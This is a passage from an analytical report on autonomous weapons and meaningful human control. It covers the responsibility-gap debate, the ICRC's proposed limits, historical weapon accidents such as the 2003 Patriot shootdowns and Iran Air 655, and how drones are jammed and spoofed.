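The tracing condition is partly an answer to an argument that the philosopher Robert Sparrow made in 2007. Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose badly, and if it learns from experience, they could not have foreseen everything it would do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for such deaths, and concluded that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody answerable. This problem is usually called a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

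Critics answer that the commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, and a commander who releases a weapon knowing it to be unpredictable takes a similar gamble. The ICRC, which also holds people rather than machines responsible, compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict to blind firing, which the law already forbids. A weapon's unpredictability therefore strengthens the case against whoever launched it.

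This works well against a reckless commander, but less well against a careful one whose superiors told her the weapon was reliable. Serious criminal charges usually require knowledge or intent, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked real control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. But the same problem arises with ordinary weapons. A pilot acting on faulty intelligence can bomb a wedding without anyone having committed a crime. Autonomous weapons give each person more occasions to assume that someone else has checked. Armies can reduce that problem with training and a clear division of duties, so Sparrow's argument does not show that responsibility must disappear. His argument is strongest against a weapon that keeps learning after launch, and the ICRC thinks such weapons are probably indiscriminate by nature and so already illegal.

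### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually comply with the law of war better than people do, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save themselves. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any strike that broke the rules coded into it. In terms of tracking, he claimed that a machine could respond to the right reasons more reliably than a frightened young soldier.

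Fear and revenge do most harm when soldiers are dealing with people, and machines are especially poor at interpreting people. The ICRC gives several examples. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one can look much alike to a sensor. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it only as a request to talk. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but remains protected if the motive is personal gain. The British doctrine of 2011 predicted that artificial intelligence able to handle such problems would probably exist in less than 15 years. In December 2025, with that period almost over, the ICRC still judged that autonomous weapons could not reliably interpret ambiguous gestures.

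Machines may well outperform people against radars and incoming missiles, but the law requires fewer fine judgments there, and a soldier's temper matters less. Arkin's governor software does not need an autonomous weapon either. An army could install it on a human-piloted drone, where it could veto an unlawful strike but never begin one. That would bring much of the benefit he hoped for without removing the pilot.

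The late Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that the rights to life and dignity forbid full autonomy in the use of force. He held that this would be so even if Arkin's prediction came true and autonomous weapons became better than humans at targeting and could save many lives (Heyns, 2017). The obvious reply is that the people who would die from human mistakes have the same rights. Trials could in principle test Arkin's prediction about accuracy, but they could not settle the disagreement about dignity.

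### The ICRC's limits

If a machine cannot cope with complicated surroundings, people can simplify the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists. Engineers can improve the car or give it a separate lane. The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons take the second approach.

The organisation wants two outright bans. One covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers weapons that target people. It would allow the remaining autonomous weapons under five restrictions, which fall into three kinds:

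- **Targets.** The weapon may strike only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while it does so, but a tank's status rarely changes between launch and impact.
- **Area, duration and scale.** The user must limit where the weapon operates, how long it stays active and how many times it can strike, and may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
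- **Interaction between person and machine.** As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

### A radar hunter over 25 square kilometres

Suppose a commander releases one loitering munition over a square of countryside five kilometres on each side. It will circle for up to 30 minutes, searching for the signal of a particular type of air-defence radar, and dive on the first match. Intelligence reports place two such radars in the square. That morning's surveillance pictures show a village in one corner.

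At launch the commander knows the target profile, the boundary, the time limit, the size of the warhead, the test results and roughly where civilians were when someone last checked. She does not know which radar will trigger the strike, where it will be or when the munition will dive. Half an hour later, the radar will almost certainly still be a military object, but its crew may have parked it beside a village clinic, a bus may have stopped next to it, or her own troops may have captured it. An unlisted civilian transmitter may also have come on with a signal close enough to match the profile, or a ceasefire may have begun.

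The longer the time limit, the more can change. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in half an hour, so a bus anywhere within 15 kilometres of the square at launch could be next to the radar when the munition strikes. Vehicles could arrive from an area of s² + 4sd + πd², including the square itself, where s is the length of the square's sides and d is the distance a vehicle can travel. This assumes vehicles drive in a straight line, so it overstates the reach of real traffic.

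| Search area | Time active | Region from which a vehicle could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | about 1,030 km² |
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | about 770 km² |
| 25 km² | 5 minutes | about 95 km² |
| 1 km² | 5 minutes | about 31 km² |

Cutting the search area to one square kilometre shrinks the region by only a quarter, while cutting the time to five minutes shrinks it by nine-tenths. A smaller search area also helps because it contains fewer buildings and the commander's staff may be able to watch all of it until launch. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment.

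The limit on targets settles whether the radar is a lawful target but does not protect the bus. Because of the village, the rule against operating near civilians would bar the commander from using the munition over this square at all, which would remove most of the danger to the bus. A video link would let an operator see the bus and cancel the dive, if the enemy was not jamming the link and the operator had enough time to react. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) warn against treating such off switches as a solution in themselves. A limit on the number of strikes makes no difference for one munition that can strike only once, but it would matter if the commander launched forty.

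She must also decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC accepts that if the munition is part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, she may judge the value of destroying a radar by its contribution to that attack. If the munition is operating alone, the advantage from that one strike has to justify the harm.

These precautions make the weapons less useful militarily. Radar crews can switch off when they expect an attack, and armies use loitering munitions partly to outwait them. If a munition could loiter for only five minutes, a crew could survive by keeping its radar off for six. A time limit reduces the scope for surprises more than the other restrictions do, but it also removes much of the reason for using the weapon. A commander would probably rather accept limits on location, such as using it only over open sea or empty desert.

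Even with every limit in place, she would not know which of the two radars the munition would hit. Governments disagree about whether that is acceptable. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes a United Nations consultation in May 2025 at which Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects a target. The ICRC said that people need control over a weapon's effects but not constant physical control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch replied that people must exercise control at the time of the attack, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. By Germany's standard, the munition could be acceptable if its limits were tight enough, but by Human Rights Watch's it would probably be unacceptable unless someone was watching.

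### Did older weapons meet the standard?

If meaningful human control required a person to guide a weapon until impact, much of ordinary warfare would fail the test, since an artillery crew cannot call back a shell. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, therefore began with the weapons that armies already use and identified three components of control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control. All three can be met before a gun crew fires. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the study, told diplomats that the components showed how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took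 no position on whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control (CNAS, 2015).

The comparison with artillery shows that constant control is too strict a requirement, but a radar-hunting munition still differs from a shell. A gunner chooses where to aim, and the shell lands near that point. If the shell is in the air for 40 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can move about 330 metres, compared with 15 kilometres during the munition's half-hour in the air. Scharre and Sayler (2016) themselves identified the main difference, which is that a fully autonomous weapon, once launched, could select its own targets over a wide area.

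Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, made a different objection. She argued that the debate concentrates too much on the person who fires, when armies spread control among the intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders who each decide part of the targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, onto coordinates other people chose, may know very little about the target, yet few would call the bomb uncontrolled. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the legal scholar Roorda went further and argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control with no operator involved at the moment of attack.

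Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that commanders could do everything the procedures would ask of them. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, listed what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained.

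Ekelhof's account describes well how armies work, and it explains why a rule aimed only at the operator would miss most of the decisions that matter. But somebody in the process chose the building targeted by the bomb dropped through cloud, while nobody, at any stage, chose the particular radar that the loitering munition hits. Involving more people in the planning can improve the limits on area, time and targets, but there would still be nobody choosing that radar.

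### Judgment or control

The American standard is human judgment, while campaigners call for human control. At the 2025 consultation, Australia and the United Kingdom described judgment as the decision about whether, where and how to use a weapon, and control as the measures that limit its effects, from design and testing to intervention during use. South Africa distinguished the two more sharply, associating control with direct operation of the weapon and oversight throughout the targeting process, and judgment with the higher-level decision to authorise its use. Germany thought control already includes an element of judgment.

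The difference between judgment and control matters in practice when the radio link fails. If the commander studies the square carefully, launches the radar hunter and then loses contact with it, she has exercised judgment but no longer has control by South Africa's definition. Australia could still count the boundary and time limit she set as control measures. A rule that required only judgment could permit weapons that nobody can recall. If a junior operator has a working abort button but doesn't know what the munition has found, he has some control but no basis for judgment. Fitting such a button might be enough to satisfy a rule that required only control.

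The compromise phrase in the Geneva talks is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it at the consultation. The American delegation argued that the law of war does not require human control as such, that control is only one way of complying with the law, and that combining "judgement" and "control" gives states more room to interpret the words differently. The United Kingdom and Australia, which supported the phrase, agreed that control is not a separate legal duty, but the United Kingdom said that people cannot ensure compliance without it.

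Armies that expect heavy jamming have a practical reason to prefer a requirement for "judgment" over one for "control", because a commander can exercise judgment fully before launch and the weapon then needs no communications link. A requirement for control pushes designers towards resilient links, short time limits and self-destruct mechanisms, all of which add expense or reduce range.

The advocacy group Article 36 told the consultation that such phrases are an "overarching shorthand" and need more specific obligations to give them substance. By August 2026, the draft text in Geneva still required human judgement and control but no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for that restriction to be restored in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Without it, a government could accept the requirement for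 human control and still argue that its weapons may target the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive, even though fleeing families may be driving similar ones.

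## Accident records: misfires, mistaken targets and runaway drones

Some weapons in service since the 1980s can select and fire at targets without an operator's approval. They are mostly used to defend ships and bases against missiles. Official inquiries into accidents with these weapons, and with weapons that needed a person's approval to fire, record what the crew could see and how long they had to act. Cases of drones that flew off after their operators lost control of them are less well documented.

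### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its radar tracks an object, its software classifies the object by flight path and other characteristics, and the crew sees the result as an icon on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise Patriot to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

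In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to direct each step of an interception. After crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it, while reducing crews' training and experience. Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him it had predicted everything that happened.

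On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

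In *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), the British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could also have checked a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board believed that if they had waited,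 Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. According to the board's summary, the crew launched the missile. Hawley, by contrast, blames both 2003 shootdowns on how the Army used the automatic mode.

American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they concluded that its failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed about the crew's conduct, but found that the rules were too weak to prevent the shooting down of a friendly aircraft.

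After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor's own seeker found a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot.

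An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. He believes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and that the launch crew may not have known they had hit an aircraft. The standby setting was supposed to give people more control, but with the batteries in automatic mode, the order to get ready led to a launch.

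### A rare error among thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles in Iraq. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed all nine. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. The panel found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures and its operators' trust in the software suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

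Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but the same two shootdowns of friendly aircraft make up about 18 percent of the 11 Patriot engagements Hawley counts in the war. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong 82 percent of the time. A test result of 99.9 percent accuracy on friendly aircraft is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe a particular alarm, because that depends on how many real missiles are in the air.

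The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, and better identification equipment. It noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many earlier exercises and nobody had fixed it. After the second shootdown, the U.S. Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, had already barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that war. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to obtain such permission, but no more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

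Hawley doubts that adding a person to the control station does much good, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Army changed its procedures and taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but did not lengthen training substantially. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script.

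### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles, but the captain made the decision to fire himself, by turning a key.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the event from the data tapes of the USS *Vincennes*. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian military, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. About three minutes later, an operator picked up an identification code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14. The airliner was transmitting only a different code, consistent with a civilian flight.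 The operator's equipment had been set to listen around the airport and did not follow the target automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, although investigators could not confirm this.

The captain had permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no sign of an attacker's radar. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, but it was climbing, as his console would have shown. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the console directly in front of him. The captain turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, still climbing in its assigned air corridor.

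About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for roughly four of them, but he effectively had less than one minute to decide. He was also directing the gun battle, with one gun out of action and the ship heeling in a sharp turn. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time.

Medical experts suggested that the petty officer's error might be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it alone would have settled the matter, and put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

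Crowe found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew could not use the data quickly enough under stress, and Crowe recommended changing the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would not have saved the airliner, because a person on *Vincennes* had approved this one.

### The Oerlikon gun

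On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during a training exercise at Lohatla. The first press account, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described a "computerised" gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells until it had emptied its magazines, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. ITWeb reported that investigators initially considered a software fault.

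The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different account, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrels so they cannot move sideways. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it, and when it fired again, it swung left and shot along the line of guns.

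Nobody would have had time to intervene during the burst, whether Lekota's or Engelbrecht's figure is right. Engelbrecht's figure of eight shells in two seconds is more plausible. Lekota had earlier said 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, which would be at least 120 shots a second from one barrel, while guns of this type fire about nine.

A military board of inquiry found that part of the mechanism linking the hand controls to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police ruled out a software fault or human negligence as the cause. Richard Young, a defence technology expert quoted by Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, disagreed about negligence.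 He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have cut the gun's power and kept it from swinging outside its permitted arc.

The two explanations could both be true, since a broken pin could have let the gun swing with no end-stop to halt it. Neither involves a computer choosing a target. The accident shows that a weapon can kill soldiers on its own side without any autonomy, and that an army may need physical barriers as well as well-tested software.

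### Runaway drones

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It was on course to leave Afghan airspace. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crewed aircraft then took "proactive measures" to bring the drone down. The drone hit a mountain, and no civilian injuries were reported.

Nearly a year later, the New York Times reported more details from leaked documents. According to the summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, the Reaper was heading towards Tajikistan and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter fired a missile that destroyed the drone's engine. At the last minute, the Reaper's operator regained control and deliberately steered it into the mountainside. The Air Force did not know how or why the crew had lost control when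 Harwood asked soon after the crash for *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*.

Other American drones crashed or vanished after losing contact that year. One was a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another disappeared on 13 May, and investigators never found the crash site. They ruled out weather, icing, crew performance, lack of fuel and poor maintenance but could not explain the lost contact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predator Dropped Comm Link*. The Predator that vanished in September 2017 was about 16 hours into its mission when its link failed, and it was still missing when the accident report came out in January 2019, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

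Two unarmed drones strayed over the United States. In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and entered restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy said a software fault had stopped the helicopter from following its stored instructions to return. The operators eventually regained control. In early 2017, an Army Shadow surveillance drone lost contact with its operators in Arizona. More than a week later, a hiker found it in Colorado, hundreds of miles away. If a drone's lost-link procedure fails, its operators cannot correct it until the link is restored.

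Drone boats have had similar problems. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a U.S. Navy test off California and that another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Neither accident involved weapons fire, but even an unarmed drone boat endangers nearby crews if it moves without warning.

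### When human intervention helped

The table sorts the main cases by the routes to lost control described earlier. The Patriot cases fit more than one route because people who could have stopped the launches relied on information or settings they did not fully understand.

| Case | How control failed | Time available | Could a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Misidentification and weak human supervision | About 1 minute | Yes, but the crew trusted the classification and fired |
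| F/A-18, 2003 | False radar track and weak human supervision | Until the missile hit | Yes, but the director's order triggered the launch and nobody aborted the missile |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | People misread correct data | Less than 1 minute for the final decision | Yes; the captain waited at first, then fired |
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Mechanical failure | About 2 seconds or less | Not in time |
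| Reaper, 2009 | Lost control, cause not public | Long enough to send a fighter | Yes, and it prevented a border crossing |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Lost link and software fault | Long enough to restore contact | Yes, once the link returned |
| Shadow, 2017 | Lost link | Long enough to cross state lines | No |

Intervention worked best when people had time and a method that did not depend on the part that had failed. The F-15E pilot could shoot out the Reaper's engine without using its radio link. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could delay, but they had no independent check. The icon on their screen came from the same classification they needed to question, and they had poor communication links with anyone who had better information. On *Vincennes*, the officer who needed independent information did not look at the nearby console that showed it.

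One fighter stopped the runaway Reaper, a large, slow aircraft flying over empty mountains. An army that lost control of 200 small, cheap drones over a city would need another way to stop them.

### Gaps in the record

Armed forces decide what the public learns about most of these accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and only a summary is public. Even an ordinary accident can stay out of public view for months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, the Air Force did not disclose the September 2023 crash of a $26.1 million Reaper until it released the investigation the following year. An inexperienced pilot's errors and an overbearing supervisor caused that crash.

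Early official accounts can also be wrong. Crowe first said the Iranian airliner was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that investigators found the plane had been flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, climbing, and inside the corridor. Anyone relying on the first announcement would have classed the disaster as a reasonable response to a threatening aircraft.

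It is also hard to tell from accident reports how often weapons fail. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many drones lost their link and came home safely, and how many false tracks Patriot crews correctly ignored. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses during the 1991 Gulf War, but these don't provide a count. Cheap drones are even harder to study, because an army is unlikely to hold a formal inquiry each time a front-line unit loses one. The lack of such data is one argument for the repository of AI incidents proposed in the United States.

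Most of the technology in these cases is old. Patriot applied fixed, human-written criteria, so the British board could identify which ones were too broad. A drone that recognises vehicles with a neural network, software that learns from examples, may make errors that investigators cannot trace to one rule. It may also recognise targets more accurately, and the old accidents cannot show which effect is larger. Hawley argues that the accidents are still relevant to human operators, because people still struggle to watch a reliable machine for hours and then take over within a minute.

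### Has a weapon resisted its operators?

None of the accidents described here involved a weapon shown to have resisted its operators. The runaway Reaper looked most like such a case because it flew on while its crew tried repeatedly to regain control. But a broken link looks the same from the ground, and the drone responded to its operator's commands once contact returned. The Oerlikon gun had a broken mechanism, and Patriot fired when its settings allowed it to.

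That does not prove that no drone has ever resisted human control, because some of the missing Predators left no wreckage to examine and classified cases may exist. But mechanical or communications failure is a far more likely explanation for those losses, since the aircraft were remotely piloted and there is no evidence that their software could plan to avoid recall.

A statistical rule of thumb holds that if an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 missions without a case of resistance, for example, the rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000. But this applies only if investigators would have recognised every case and the weapons were capable of resisting. Ten thousand flights by drones that cannot plan around an order to stop provide almost no information about a future drone that can.

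## Hijacking, jamming and deception of drones

In war, an enemy tries to make drones fail, and it can attack the video a drone sends, the orders it receives, the signals it navigates by or the images it uses to recognise a target. Most of the accidents described so far happened without anyone trying to make the weapon fail.

### How interference works

The mildest form of interference is eavesdropping. Anyone within range with a suitable receiver can watch a drone's video if the signal is unencrypted. This lets an enemy see where the camera is pointed but not control the drone.

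Jamming can block either the control link to the operator or the much weaker signals from navigation satellites. A drone that loses only the control link can still determine its position but receives no orders. If it loses only the satellite signals, the operator can still command it, but it must find its position another way.

Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with false ones, which lets an enemy divert a drone without sending it any commands. According to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*, a receiver calculates its position by comparing how long signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors produce large position errors. If false signals place a drone 10 kilometres east of its true position while it is flying to stored coordinates,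 its autopilot will steer west to compensate, and the drone will arrive 10 kilometres west of its target.

In a command takeover, the drone accepts the enemy's commands as if they came from its operator. The enemy could then fly the drone, point its camera and perhaps release its weapons. To take over, the enemy must get past any check the drone makes on who is sending the commands, or break into the ground station's computers. News reports call both spoofing and takeover "hijacking", but spoofing does not give the enemy the operator's controls.

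An army can deceive a drone's image recognition without using radio, by setting out inflatable tanks, changing a launcher's outline with netting or putting a heater inside a wooden box. Software that learned from photographs may also rely on irrelevant details, as one classifier did when it used snow to tell wolves from huskies. An enemy who discovers these details could use them to hide a real launcher or make a harmless lorry look like one. If the enemy also jams the control link, no operator can correct the mistake.

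### Four early cases

*Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, December 2009) reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. The Pentagon confirmed the interception, but officials said there was no proof that the militants had altered any flights (Mark 2009, *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds*). The video was unencrypted, and the American government had known this since the Predator's first missions over the Balkans in the 1990s (The Christian Science Monitor, *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*). Senior officers reportedly dismissed the risk in 2004 (De Luce 2009, *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*).

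The second case concerned computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan. *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that a virus was recording every key the pilots pressed and that several attempts to remove it had failed, although missions continued. The U.S. Air Force (2011) replied that the malware stole log-in credentials and did not record keystrokes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the infected machines supported the ground stations but were separate from the system that controlled the aircraft.

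The two accounts also differ on how the Air Force's network defenders learned of the infection. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, wrote that the base did not disclose it for two weeks and that the defenders learned of it from his reporting. The Air Force said the defenders had found the malware themselves and told the base. In neither account did an outsider fly a drone. But the malware was on portable hard drives that staff used to move data between systems, and protecting the radio link would not stop malware from reaching the ground equipment this way.

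Later in 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone, apparently intact. In *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had spoofed the drone by overwhelming the satellite signal that guided it and feeding it a false position, so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its own base. A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". According to SecurityWeek, General Norton Schwartz, then head of the U.S. Air Force, later said that the Air Force knew the cause of the loss but would not release it, and that Iran had nothing to do with it.

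American specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical obstacles to hijack the drone. Iran had the drone, but how Iran obtained it remains unproven. Iran had a reason to exaggerate its skill and the United States had a reason to hide a weakness, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question.

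A test in New Mexico the following June made the Iranian story look less far-fetched. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security invited civilian researchers to the White Sands Missile Range, where a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone hovering at about 60 feet. The team transmitted from a hilltop a kilometre away, using equipment that cost about $1,000 and software that had taken four years to write, according to an account republished by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory. The false signals indicated the helicopter was climbing, so its autopilot put it into a steep descent. Someone used the manual override and stopped the fall 10 feet above the ground, AIN (2012) reported.

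The test showed that an outsider can move a drone by falsifying its position, without access to its control link. It did not show that anyone could do the same to an armed military drone. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* describes the researchers' concern as civilian satellite navigation, which uses public signals, whereas armed forces can use encrypted ones. The team also did not take over the helicopter's commands. The manual override still worked, which prevented a crash.

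### Diverted drones in the Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine now routinely spoof each other's drones. A Belarusian monitoring group told Euronews (2024) that Russian drones had been flying "systematically" into Belarus since July 2024, pushed there by Ukrainian electronic warfare. The group counted 151 that November, according to Warrior Maven, which quoted an analyst as saying that so many ended up in Belarus because spoofing shifts a drone's course gradually instead of turning it straight round.

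In 2026 the larger problem for NATO was Ukrainian drones. Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, along routes that pass close to the Baltic states. Within about 48 hours in March, stray drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, and one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) noted that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine and that such distances magnify small navigational errors. Over 1,000 kilometres, an uncorrected three-degree heading error puts a drone about 52 kilometres off course, roughly enough to reach Auvere from a route to Ust-Luga. Jamming could therefore explain such a miss without anyone having steered the drone.

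On 7 May a drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot, damaging empty tanks. The dispute over Latvia's response brought down its government. On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO patrol shot down another drone over Estonia, about 15 minutes after it crossed from Russia, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026).

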